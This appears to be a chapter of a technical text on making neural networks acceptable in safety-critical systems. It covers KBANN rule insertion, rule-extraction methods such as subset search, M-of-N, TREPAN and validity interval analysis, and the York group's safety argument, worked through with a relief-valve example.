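Rule insertion starts from a description of what a network knows, which tests and error bounds do not provide. An expert writes down what they know about the task as if-then rules, a program converts the rules into a network that gives the same answers, and training on examples then corrects the rules where they are wrong or incomplete. The result is a hybrid network, one whose parts correspond to symbolic rules.

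The York group based its first proposal on KBANN, a hybrid network that Towell and Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin and described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). They were machine-learning researchers who wanted accurate answers from few examples, and they were not working on safety. Their contribution was to train the network after building it from rules. They did not claim to be the first to turn rules into networks, since McCulloch and Pitts had shown how to do this with simple threshold units in 1943.

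### From rules to weights

KBANN accepts rules of the form "conclusion if condition and condition". A condition can be negated, and it can be the conclusion of another rule, so the rules usually form a hierarchy. Rules cannot be circular or contain variables, which excludes a rule about "any pump that has failed". Known facts become the network's inputs, final conclusions become its outputs, and intermediate conclusions become its hidden units.

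Suppose an expert knows only one of the two situations in which the relief valve should open, and writes "open if H and P" (temperature high and pressure high). KBANN creates a unit for "open" and links it to H and P. Each link has a weight of ω, or −ω if the rule requires the condition to be false. The threshold is (n − ½)ω, where n is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they had found to work well. The weights on H and P are then 4, and the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6. With both inputs on, the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 2 and the output is 0.88. With only one on, the sum falls 2 short and the output is 0.12. The threshold is always half a weight below the total for a satisfied rule, so a single missing condition switches the unit off.

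An expert who also knew about the pump would add "open if P and F". Linking all three inputs to one unit with weights of 4 and a threshold of 6 would let any two inputs open the valve, including H and F, which no rule combines. KBANN avoids this by first giving each alternative its own intermediate conclusion: "A if H and P", "B if P and F", "open if A" and "open if B". The units for A and B have weights of 4 and thresholds of 6, as before. The output unit has a weight of 4 on each and a threshold of ω/2 = 2, so either is enough to open the valve.

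Towell and Shavlik write that the weights and thresholds make the network respond exactly as the rules do. With ω at 4, this holds only for fairly small rule sets. A unit with one condition unmet still outputs 0.12 instead of 0, and these remainders add up. If "open" had five alternatives, each with one condition unmet, the output unit would receive 5 × 0.12 × 4 = 2.4 against a threshold of 2, and the valve would open although no rule applied. A larger ω makes the remainders smaller, but it also pushes the units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where training is slower. An engineer should therefore test the new network against its rules before training it.

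At this stage the network can use only the inputs that the rules mention. KBANN next numbers the units by level, which is the length of the longest path from each unit back to an input. It adds hidden units if the user asks for them, and any inputs that the expert thinks relevant but left out of the rules. It then links each unit to every unit one level below, giving the new links a weight of zero. Finally, it adds a tiny random number to every weight and threshold, because identical units might otherwise stay identical throughout training. In the single-rule valve network, F becomes an input with a weight near zero, so it has no noticeable effect on the output at first, though training can increase its effect.

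### How training changes a rule

KBANN trains the network by back-propagation, but Towell and Shavlik replaced the usual squared error with the cross-entropy, −[t log y + (1 − t) log(1 − y)], where y is the network's output and t is the correct answer. A network built from rules starts out with outputs near 0 or 1. The squared-error correction contains the factor y(1 − y), which almost vanishes for such outputs, even when they are wrong. This factor cancels out when cross-entropy is used, so a confident mistake produces a large correction.

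Suppose the plant's owner trains the single-rule network on new records in which the pump failed at high pressure while the tank was cool. For simplicity, suppose also that training changes only the weight on F, raising it from near 0 to 3. When P and F are on, the weighted sum minus the threshold is now 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 and the output is 0.73, so the valve correctly opens. But the output is also 0.73 when H and F are on without P, so the valve now opens in a case that neither the expert's rule nor the new records covered.

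| Inputs that are on | Valve should be | One rule inserted | Same network after F rises to 3 | Both rules inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | closed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| H | closed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| P | closed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| F | closed | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| H, P | open | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| H, F | closed | 0.12 | **0.73** | 0.26 |
| P, F | open | **0.12** | 0.73 | 0.88 |
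| H, P, F | open | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The unit that began as "open if H and P" now computes "open if any two of the three are on", but the design documents still give the old rule for it. Towell and Shavlik recognised that this happens because KBANN adds no units during training. The network can therefore learn a missing rule only by altering an existing one, which makes the network hard to interpret and may spoil a correct rule. They suggested adding new units for new rules. In the table's last column, where the expert supplied both rules at the outset, the network gets all eight rows right without training.

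Other hybrid networks had the same problem. Towell and Shavlik describe Katz's 1989 network, which learned to classify faster by adding connections that bypassed its intermediate stages. It soon lost its resemblance to the original rules, and nobody could express its corrections as new rules.

### The experiments on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems from molecular biology. The smaller one was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before a gene. They had 106 examples, each a sequence of 57 letters (A, C, G or T), and half of the examples were promoters. A colleague, Noordewier, took 14 rules from the biological literature. The top rule requires "contact" and "conformation", "contact" requires suitable patterns in two regions, and the lowest rules specify the letters that must appear at each position. These rules were too strict to be useful by themselves,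 since they classified none of the 106 examples as a promoter.

The larger problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out unneeded DNA when it makes a protein. Noordewier's 23 rules correctly classified 61% of the 3,190 examples, each 60 letters long. The rules found only 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other. Most of their correct classifications came from labelling nearly every example "neither".

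Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with six programs that learn only from examples, including an ordinary back-propagation network, a decision-tree program and a method that copies the answer of the most similar example. On promoters they also tried two methods biologists had devised. They left out one promoter example at a time, trained on the other 105 and tested on the one left out. They repeated this with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, training 11,660 KBANN networks in all. KBANN made fewer errors than every other method on both problems, although on splice junctions it was only marginally better than ordinary networks and one other program.

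The scoring was generous to all the methods. An example counted as an error only if a method got it wrong in most of the eleven orderings, and the answer for each ordering came from the average output of ten networks. An engineer who installs a single network does not benefit from this averaging and voting. When Towell and Shavlik used a simple average error on splice junctions instead, KBANN went from slightly ahead of ordinary networks at 900 training examples to 1.2 percentage points behind.

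KBANN's advantage was much clearer with small training sets, where its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on both problems. On promoters, it needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of its error rate with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. The gap narrowed as examples were added, and with the largest splice-junction training set the ordinary network's error rate was two points lower. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the splice-junction rules either contained little useful structure or kept the network from finding a different and better solution.

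KBANN also did better than programs that revise the rules directly, without converting them into a network. On promoters, it was consistently at least five percentage points more accurate than two of these programs, EITHER and Labyrinth-k. With 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for a third program, FOCL, which needed slight changes to the promoter rules before it could use them.

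To find the source of KBANN's advantage, Towell and Shavlik built networks with its layout but random weights, which did no better than ordinary networks. They also linked ordinary networks at first only to the inputs mentioned in the rules, then gradually restored the missing links. The best of these, with 15% restored, beat an ordinary network but not KBANN. Neither the layout nor the choice of inputs alone explained the advantage. The rules helped most by giving the network useful intermediate conclusions that it would otherwise have had to learn.

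In a final set of experiments, Towell and Shavlik damaged the promoter rules before inserting them. Inverting conditions, so that a rule required a letter to be absent instead of present, did the most harm. Once they had inverted 30% of the conditions, KBANN did worse than an ordinary network. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, even at a rate of one for every two genuine ones. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network when they deleted up to 10% of the rules, and adding random rules had little effect. The result for random rules is weak evidence of robustness, because a random rule with four conditions matches only one DNA sequence in 256 and so would rarely have affected an answer. They concluded that "it is better to say too much than too little", but that saying nothing is better than inserting something absolutely false.

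These are good results for a method that has to learn from few examples, as it would from plant records of rare failures. However, an error rate of 7.5% is far too high for a relief valve. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on all 106 promoter examples would have supported a claim of no better than one error in 35. The experiments used letters as inputs, whereas a plant supplies continuous measurements. KBANN can accept such measurements if the user divides the scale into ranges, but its developers had mainly tested yes/no and categorical inputs. They mention later work on a process-control problem, which is closer to the valve.

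The tolerance of bad rules also has a drawback for safety. The promoter rules rejected every example, yet most of the trained networks fitted their training data perfectly, so training must have reversed the rules' answer on the promoters in that data. Back-propagation cannot distinguish a mistaken biological rule from a vital safety rule, and it will override either if the training examples contradict it strongly enough.

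### What a safety engineer gains

Inserting rules gives the engineer a known starting point. Before training, people who understand the plant can read the rules, argue about them and check them against the hazard analysis, which they cannot do with random starting weights. The units also have names, so if the valve opens wrongly, the engineer can check whether A or B was responsible. This narrows the search even if a unit's name no longer describes it exactly after training.

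But the inserted rules may not survive training. Towell and Shavlik list as their first limitation that people cannot understand what a trained KBANN network has learned and the network cannot explain its decisions, which makes it hard to convince experts that it is reliable. Kurd and Kelly wanted assurance that an output that was once safe would not become flawed as the network learned. Inserting rules cannot provide this assurance unless something also restricts the learning.

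Freezing all the weights after training keeps any changes training has made, so the valve would still open for H and F. Freezing particular rules before training is more useful. KBANN does this with "definitional" rules, whose weights cannot change and whose units have no links beyond those in the rule. In the splice-junction network, for example, Towell and Shavlik fixed the units that defined groups of letters.

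An engineer could use definitional rules to protect part of the valve's behaviour. Suppose "A if H and P", "open if A" and "open if C" are all fixed, and C is a free unit with weak links to every input. Training can teach C to recognise a failed pump at high pressure. C might also learn something wrong, but its fixed positive weight on the output means it can only push the valve towards opening. The engineer can therefore prove in a few lines that the output never falls below 0.82 when H and P are both on, whatever C has learned. The method works because needless opening is harmless here and the engineer already knew the rule. If needless opening could also be dangerous, C would need restrictions too.

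Engineers could also let the weights change, but only a little. Towell and Shavlik describe an extra term for the error function that penalises departures from the original weights:

penalty = λ Σ (ωᵢ − ωᵢ,₀)² / (1 + (ωᵢ − ωᵢ,₀)²)

Here ωᵢ,₀ is the starting value of weight ωᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to keep trained networks readable, but none of the paper's experiments used it. It would be a poor safety limit because it can never exceed λ for any one weight, however far that weight moves. Raising the weight on F from 0 to 3 adds 0.9λ, and raising it further to 10 adds only another 0.09λ. The penalty favours a few large changes over many small ones, which makes the rules easier to read, but a single large change may be enough to cause an accident.

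A hard limit on each weight is safer, but it can prevent useful learning. If the engineer fixes everything in the single-rule network except the weight on F, and keeps that weight below 2, the valve will never open for H and F, because the total stays below 4 + 2 − 6 = 0. The same sum applies to P and F, so the network can never learn the missing case. Training can separate the two cases only if it is free to make the weight on P larger than the weight on H. Kurd and Kelly had warned of this trade-off between safety and performance.

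The remaining option is to let training change the rules and then extract them again so that people can review them. Towell and Shavlik had already developed an extraction method for KBANN, and researchers have continued to combine insertion with extraction. Elsarrar applied the combination to a different type of network in *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance of a Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Network* (2019). The value of this approach for safety depends on how faithfully the extracted rules describe the network. The rules also go out of date if the network keeps learning in service.

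### The first York proposal

The York group's 2003 proposal combined these replies. It followed the cycle that Shavlik described in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (1992), of inserting rules, training the network and extracting rules, and added hazard analysis. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) say that hybrid networks appealed to them because the orderly layout lets engineers analyse a network part by part and makes its rules easier to extract than an ordinary network's. They also cite evidence that hybrid networks can outperform programs that work on rules alone.

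In the KBANN version, engineers would examine the rules extracted after the main training and consider what would happen if later learning added, removed or inverted a condition in a rule. Towell and Shavlik had damaged rules in the same three ways to measure the effect on accuracy. The York analysis was concerned with hazards instead, and its results would set limits on the network's weights. The network could then keep learning within those limits while the system was in use. The full lifecycle built around this step is part of the York safety argument.

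For "open if H and P", adding F as a condition would keep the valve shut in a hot tank at high pressure whenever the pump was working, and the tank could burst. Inverting either condition would also keep the valve shut when both were high. Removing H would make the valve open on high pressure alone, which only wastes fluid. The engineer would therefore forbid additions and inversions but could allow H to be removed. This is almost the reverse of the ranking in the DNA experiments, where added conditions were among the least harmful kinds of damage.

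For a single unit, the engineer can express this as conditions on the weights. The valve must open whenever H and P are on, whether or not the pump has failed, so the sum of the weights on H and P must exceed the threshold both with and without the weight on F. A training program could reject any step that broke either condition. The network whose weight on F rose to 3 meets both conditions, because its sums of 8 and 11 are above the threshold of 6. Its only error is to open the valve needlessly, which the hazard analysis correctly treats as tolerable.

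Training can also change a rule in ways other than adding, removing or inverting a condition. Changing a single weight produced "open if any two of the three are on", which amounts to three rules in one unit. Kurd, Kelly and Austin give the three kinds of change as examples, not a complete list, but they also expect the analysis to identify completely how learning may refine the rules. A complete analysis is much harder in a network with several levels, because changing one intermediate conclusion affects every rule that uses it. The York paper outlines the analysis but does not report testing it on a KBANN network.

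The analysis also starts from the rules the engineers have. The faulty valve network from the plant records almost ignores the pump, yet it satisfies both conditions on the weights, since 6 and 6.5 are above its threshold of 5. To catch the fault, someone would have to notice that a rule was missing, which is a job for hazard analysis of the plant rather than analysis of the network. The York group later moved from KBANN to fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. With these, it could set limits directly on the numbers inside each rule.

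## Extracting rules from a trained network

Once training has changed an inserted rule, the design documents no longer describe the network. In rule extraction, a program produces a new description by deriving if-then rules from the trained network that should give the same outputs. Engineers can then check these rules against the hazard analysis, as they did with the inserted rules. Some extraction methods need a network that started from rules, such as KBANN, while others work on any network.

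Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the methods by how much of the network's interior they use. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit from its weights and then link these rules. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights and learn rules from the network's outputs for many inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, call this scheme the ADT taxonomy, after Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. A safety assessor needs to know which kind of method produced a set of rules, because rules can look like white-box evidence even when they come entirely from inputs and outputs.

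Researchers judge the extracted rules by four measures. *Understanding the data*, a guide to these methods, groups them under rule quality. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer on new examples. Fidelity is how often they give the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. Consistency is whether rules extracted after separate training sessions classify new examples the same way. Comprehensibility is hard to measure, so researchers usually count the rules and their conditions instead.

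Accurate rules can have poor fidelity to the network. "Open if P, and either H or F" gives the right answer for all eight combinations of the relief valve's inputs (H for high temperature, P for high pressure, F for a failed pump). The faulty network trained on plant records leaves the valve shut for P and F without H, so the rule matches that network on only seven. An engineer who wants to replace the network could use this rule, but it would mislead one who has to assess the network, because it does not show the network's one dangerous output.

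### Searching the weights of each unit

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compared two decompositional methods on trained KBANN networks. The older one, subset search, had been the usual approach since the late 1980s. It relies on every unit's output being close to 0 or 1, so that each link contributes either its full weight or nothing. The program looks for sets of links whose combined weight exceeds the unit's threshold, starting with single links and moving on to pairs and larger sets. It then discards any rule that a shorter one covers.

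The valve unit that began as "open if H and P" ended its training with weights of 4 for H, 4 for P and 3 for F, and a threshold of 6. No single weight exceeds 6, but H and P together give 8, and F with either of them gives 7. The program therefore returns three rules: "open if H and P", "open if H and F" and "open if P and F". It discards the set of all three inputs because the smaller sets already cover it. The rule for H and F shows the change that was missing from the design documents.

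The rule must also account for negative weights. Suppose the unit also had a link of weight −3 from a maintenance switch. H and P exceed the threshold by only 2, so turning the switch on would bring the total below the threshold, and the rule would become "open if H and P and the switch is off".

Subset search can misdescribe a network whose units' outputs are not close enough to 0 or 1. For example, in a KBANN network with five alternative rules, outputs of 0.12 from unsatisfied rules can together open the valve. Subset search treats each 0.12 as zero, so it would return exactly the five rules that the engineer inserted and miss the unwanted opening.

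The number of possible sets doubles with each added link, so programs have to limit the search on units with many links. Towell and Shavlik describe a 1988 system by Saito and Nakano that allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. For one of their DNA problems, even the lowest safe limit on conditions could have meant examining more than 100,000 sets, so they limited the number of rules instead. Either limit can leave out conditions under which a unit switches on.

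### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the rules from subset search were fragments of a simpler pattern, "at least M of these N conditions". The valve's three rules can be written as one, "open if at least two of H, P and F". Without this form, a unit that needs any 5 of 10 conditions takes 252 rules, and one that needs any 10 of 20 takes 184,756.

Their M-of-N method looks for this pattern directly, in six steps:

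1. Group the links into each unit by weight, repeatedly merging the two closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that can never change whether the unit switches on, along with groups that made no difference to any training example.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain only the thresholds, using a steeper sigmoid so that the units behave more like switches.
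5. Write each unit as a rule in which the conclusion holds if the weighted count of satisfied conditions exceeds the threshold.
6. Remove the weights and thresholds from the rule where possible, unless this would take more than five rules.

In the paper's example, a unit has four links with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. No combination of the four weak links can affect the result, so the method removes them and returns a rule requiring at least two of the other three conditions. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, which is far slower than doubling with every link.

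For the valve unit, the published setting of 0.25 keeps F in its own group. The method returns two rules, "H and P" and "F with either H or P", which together are equivalent to "at least two of the three". A looser setting that grouped all three weights would average them to 3.67. Any two inputs would then give 7.33, above the threshold of 6, and the method would return that single rule.

Averaging can also produce a seriously wrong rule. Suppose training had left the threshold at 7.5. The network would still open the valve for H and P, which give 8, but not for the other two pairs, which give 7. With all three weights averaged to 3.67, no pair reaches 7.5, and the extracted rule becomes "open only if all three are on". If an engineer installed this rule in place of the network, the valve would stay shut for H and P alone, and the tank could burst.

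The published setting avoids this mistake because it groups H with P, and F is then removed because it cannot change the outcome. But weights of 4, 4 and 3.8 are close enough to share a group, and with a threshold of 7.9 they lead to the same wrong rule. The true sum for H and P is 8, which is above the threshold, but averaging the weights lowers it to 7.87, which is below.

Towell and Shavlik included the fourth step because averaging and removing links can raise the error rate. If the training examples include a hot tank at high pressure with a working pump, retraining lowers the threshold until two inputs are enough to open the valve again. But any two inputs will now open it, because averaging has made H, P and F interchangeable, and no threshold can restore "H and P" on its own. Retraining therefore makes the rules fit the training examples again, but they may still differ from the network.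 Retraining also can't correct the rule if the examples never include the dangerous case.

### What the DNA experiments found

Towell and Shavlik tested the M-of-N and subset methods on all 106 promoter examples and 1,000 of the splice-junction examples, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from, and significantly more accurate than the subset rules or the rules from three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules matched the accuracy of the networks and two of those programs (the third could not handle the problem), while the subset rules were much less accurate.

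The M-of-N rules were also much shorter. For promoters, subset search produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, while the M-of-N method produced nine rules from one network with 3,000 links. Towell and Shavlik admitted that even these were "somewhat murky", because many of the conditions still carried weights. The rules did clearly show that the network had learned to disregard "conformation", which the biologists' rules had required.

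On the training examples, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the networks 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for subset search. When the network was wrong, however, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on splice junctions. The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so when the rules disagree with a wrong network, they are right. An assessor who read the promoter rules would therefore have seen correct behaviour in nine out of ten cases where the network made a mistake, but an assessor needs rules that show those mistakes. The figures are based on few mistakes, since the networks had been trained on these same examples.

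Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules are accurate because the M-of-N method removes most of the weak links through which a trained network picks up coincidences in its examples. In a further test on two artificial problems with 432 possible inputs each, the rules nearly always became perfect with fewer training examples than the network needed. Removing weak links helps a biologist who wants to learn about DNA, but for a safety engineer it means that the extracted rules may omit the links that make the network dangerous.

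### Learning a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) took the pedagogical approach with a program called TREPAN. It treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network supplies the answers. The program produces a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each reply leads to another question or to a final answer.

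TREPAN first replaces the known answers in the training set with the network's own outputs. To choose a question for the tree, it also generates new examples and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 examples to work with. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples in the lower branches, but TREPAN can always create more that fit the branch. It draws each variable's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. A generated example can therefore combine high pressure, a failed pump and a cool tank even if that combination never appears in the plant records.

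The program picks the single question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N question. For the valve unit with weights of 4, 4 and 3 and a threshold of 6, it might start with "is H on?", extend this to "are H and P both on?" and then to "are at least two of H, P and F on?". The last question separates the answers perfectly, so the tree needs only that one question.

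TREPAN chooses which branch of the tree to expand next by multiplying the fraction of inputs that reach the branch by the fraction of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 20% of inputs and disagrees with the network on a tenth of them scores 0.02, so TREPAN expands it before a branch that receives 1% and disagrees on half, which scores 0.005. This raises average fidelity efficiently, but it leaves rare situations until last, and TREPAN may reach its tree-size limit before it expands the branches that cover them.

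Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems, limiting each tree to 15 questions. The figures are for examples held back from training.

| Problem | Examples | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree's fidelity to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (larger set) | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
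| US congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees averaged between nine and twelve questions and were more accurate than the trees that two standard programs learned directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. For protein-coding DNA, one of those programs needed 155 questions, compared with ten for TREPAN. Craven and Shavlik reasonably describe the trees as close approximations of the networks, but the trees and networks disagreed on between 4% and 14% of examples. On both DNA problems, they disagreed more often than the network was wrong.

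TREPAN stops splitting a branch when it is 95% confident that the network produces the same output for at least 95% of the inputs reaching that branch. This rule can hide a dangerous fault that affects few of those inputs. Suppose training had given F a weight of −3 instead of 3, with weights of 4 on H and P and a threshold of 6 as before. With H and P present and the pump working, the sum would be 8 and the valve would open. If the pump failed as well, the sum would drop to 5 and the valve would stay shut when it was most needed.

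Suppose also that high temperature (H) and high pressure (P) each appear in a tenth of the plant's records, and a failed pump (F) in one in 1,000. Only one query in 100,000 would combine all three, so TREPAN would probably generate no such case when choosing its first question, which would be "are H and P both on?" When both are on, the network opens the valve for 99.9% of queries. That satisfies the stopping rule, so the finished tree would be "open if H and P". An engineer would approve that rule, and it would almost always match the network. Subset search would have returned "open if H and P and not F", which makes the fault obvious.

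### Proving one rule at a time

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun of the University of Bonn published validity interval analysis, a method that can prove that a rule holds for a network. He objected that unit-by-unit extraction requires units with clear individual meanings, which most networks lack. His method uses the weights, but the rules it checks link the network's inputs directly to its outputs.

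The method proves rules by contradiction. To check the rule "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the valve opens", the program assumes that the inputs lie in those ranges but the valve stays shut. It then works forwards and backwards through the network, narrowing the range of values that each unit could have. If some unit is left with no possible value, the assumption was false and the rule is proven for every input in the ranges, including untested ones.

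A single unit can show both directions. Suppose H, P and F are continuous readings from 0 to 1, with weights of 4, 4 and 3 and a threshold of 6, and the rule is "open if H and P are both at least 0.9". Working forwards, the smallest sum the rule's conditions allow is 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2, which is 1.2 above the threshold. The valve stays shut only if the sum is at or below the threshold, so assuming that it stays shut leads to a contradiction, which proves the rule.

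If the rule is only "open if P is at least 0.9", the forward step finds no contradiction. Working backwards, the program assumes that the valve is shut, so 4H + 4P + 3F can be at most 6. Since 4P is at least 3.6, H can be at most 0.6. This does not prove the rule, but it shows that any counterexample must have H at 0.6 or below. So the rule "open if P is at least 0.9 and H is above 0.6" is true.

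In a network with several layers, the program uses linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a sum under given limits. It treats the layers one at a time, so it allows some combinations of values that could never occur together. As a result, it sometimes fails to confirm a true rule but never confirms a false one, which would be the worse error in safety evidence.

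The program also needs rules to check. In Thrun's main experiment, it generated them by starting from a single random input and widening the range around it for as long as the proof succeeded. The network, trained on 8,192 examples, predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. The arm stood on a table, so some combinations of angles would drive it into the surface and damage it. The rules classified combinations as safe or unsafe.

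Some of the rules were very general. One classified the arm as safe whenever its second joint was at or below 90.5 degrees and its third at or below 27.3 degrees, regardless of the other joints, and this covered 17.1% of all possible combinations of joint angles. But further rules covered less and less. On average, ten rules covered 30.2% of the combinations, 100 covered 47.8%, 1,000 covered 61.6% and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The gaps were near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where the tip is close to the table. Since the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box, no finite number of rules could fill the gaps completely. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn every network into a short and accurate set of rules.

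Each proof also shows only that the network predicts a safe position throughout a range of angles. The arm itself is safe there only if the predictions are correct.

### From safe rules to a safe network

Engineers can use extracted rules in a safety case by arguing that the network is safe because the rules are safe and describe the network. They are well equipped to judge whether nine readable rules are safe, but showing that the rules describe the network is much harder.

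The 1995 survey considered safety. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, restates its aims and writes that access to a system's internal states is mandatory in fields such as air traffic control, power plants and surgery. Extracted rules can also help an experienced user predict where a network will fail or identify situations that its training data barely covered. NASA's contractors later extracted rules from a flight-control network for review. But Diederich acknowledges that extraction algorithms "do not allow for verification", since they do not prove that a system meets its specification. He considers extraction about halfway to verification, because engineers can at least compare the rules with the specification. This is a fair judgement of M-of-N and TREPAN, but it understates Thrun's method, which does prove individual rules.

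The published fidelity figures are too low for a demanding safety claim. To use safe rules as evidence that a network fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an engineer must show that the network disagrees dangerously with the rules less often than that. A fidelity of 99% allows one disagreement in 100 and does not measure how many disagreements are dangerous. Higher fidelity may still not be enough, because the valve network with a weight of −3 on F could match its TREPAN tree on 99.999% of demands and still leave the valve shut in a hot tank at high pressure with a failed pump.

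Engineers can measure fidelity much more thoroughly than these experiments did, because comparing a network's outputs with those of its rules doesn't require the correct answers. A million random comparisons would probably expose a disagreement that occurs once in 100,000 demands. Engineers can also choose inputs from the hazard analysis, such as every combination that includes a failed pump. However, the random comparisons depend on a realistic model of the inputs, and the chosen inputs cover only the hazards that engineers have thought of.

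Longer rule sets can be more faithful to the network, but they are harder to read. Craven and Shavlik limited the size of TREPAN's trees to keep them comprehensible, but acknowledged that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity. Diederich writes that large sets of extracted rules offer little or no explanation. Nobody could usefully review 10,000 rules about a robot arm by reading them, and even those rules did not cover the positions closest to the table. Fuzzy rules have a similar problem, because their number can multiply with each added input.

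Engineers can instead install the rules and discard the network. Fidelity then no longer matters, and they can inspect and test the rules like any other software. On Towell and Shavlik's DNA problems this would have caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and on Craven and Shavlik's four problems it would have reduced accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. The network would still have been worth training, since the trees extracted from it were more accurate than those learned directly from the data. For a small task such as the valve, this is probably the best option. The rules still need their own hazard analysis, which should catch a rule like "open only if all three are on". The system also cannot learn in service unless engineers repeat the extraction and review after every change.

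The other reply is to keep the network and prove only the rules on which safety depends. The engineer takes these from the hazard analysis instead of extracting them, and uses validity interval analysis to check that the network satisfies each one. There may be only a few such rules, even if a complete description of the network would need thousands. Engineers could also restrict the network to inputs for which a proof exists. For the robot arm, they would treat the 15.6% of combinations not covered by the 10,000 rules as unsafe. This would be a sound precaution, but an arm that has to pick things up from the table would need some of those positions.

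### How hard it is to check a rule

Proving rules can take a very long time, and better algorithms may not change this. Researchers were studying the question soon after Thrun's paper, as shown by the title of Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996). In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common modern type in which each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. One input that breaks a false rule is enough to show quickly that it is false, but no known method can quickly confirm a true rule for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

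Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a set of statements such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means finding values of true and false that satisfy them all. The network is not much larger than the puzzle, and its output reaches 1 only if every statement is satisfied. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would also settle every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that in decades of trying. The rule in this proof is already very simple, so writing simpler rules would not remove the difficulty.

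The same result holds for M-of-N rules and for networks made only of on/off units. Wurm also shows that checking whether a set of rules contradicts itself or leaves some outputs undecided is at least as hard. These results describe the worst case, and many individual checks are easy. Checking the valve unit takes one line of arithmetic, and Thrun reported reasonable running times on his networks. But an engineer who starts a proof on a large network has no guarantee that the proof will finish in a useful time.

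Another of Wurm's theorems shows that no finite set of interval or M-of-N rules can determine a ReLU network's exact numerical output for every input, unless that output is always the same. Wurm finds a small region where the output varies and where each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Slightly rearranging the outputs within that region gives a different network that still obeys every rule. The theorem applies only to exact numbers, so it does not prevent a complete set of rules for a yes/no decision, such as whether to open the valve for each of the eight combinations of inputs.

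Wurm reports knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but this overlooks Thrun's work from thirty years before. Wurm adds an explanation of why such verification is difficult. Engineers can prove that a particular ReLU network obeys a particular rule if the computation finishes, but a high fidelity score on test examples does not prove this.

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, report that subset search is still a widely used decompositional approach and that extracting rules after training remains difficult for large networks. Some developers therefore add penalties during training that leave fewer connections between units, because simpler networks are easier to check and convert into rules.

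## The York safety argument and its development lifecycle

Extracted rules, error bounds and test results each support a claim about a network, but an assessor also needs to know which claims would together show that the network is acceptably safe. Kurd and Kelly proposed four such claims in 2003. The York group then designed a development lifecycle to produce the evidence for them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

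The 2003 argument is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which breaks a safety claim into sub-claims, context and evidence. Researchers at York devised GSN in the 1990s because their industrial partners wanted to present the reasoning of a safety case at several levels of detail. *The Goal Structuring Notation* traces GSN to Toulmin's model of argument and to methods for dividing a system's goals into requirements. It is an account of GSN's influence written for REF, Britain's assessment of university research. Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register were among the first companies to try GSN.

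Engineers read a GSN diagram from the top down. Rectangles hold goals, which are claims that the finished argument must support. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal divides into smaller ones. Circles hold solutions, which are evidence such as test reports. Rounded boxes give the context for a goal, and a diamond under a goal means that its supporting argument has not yet been developed.

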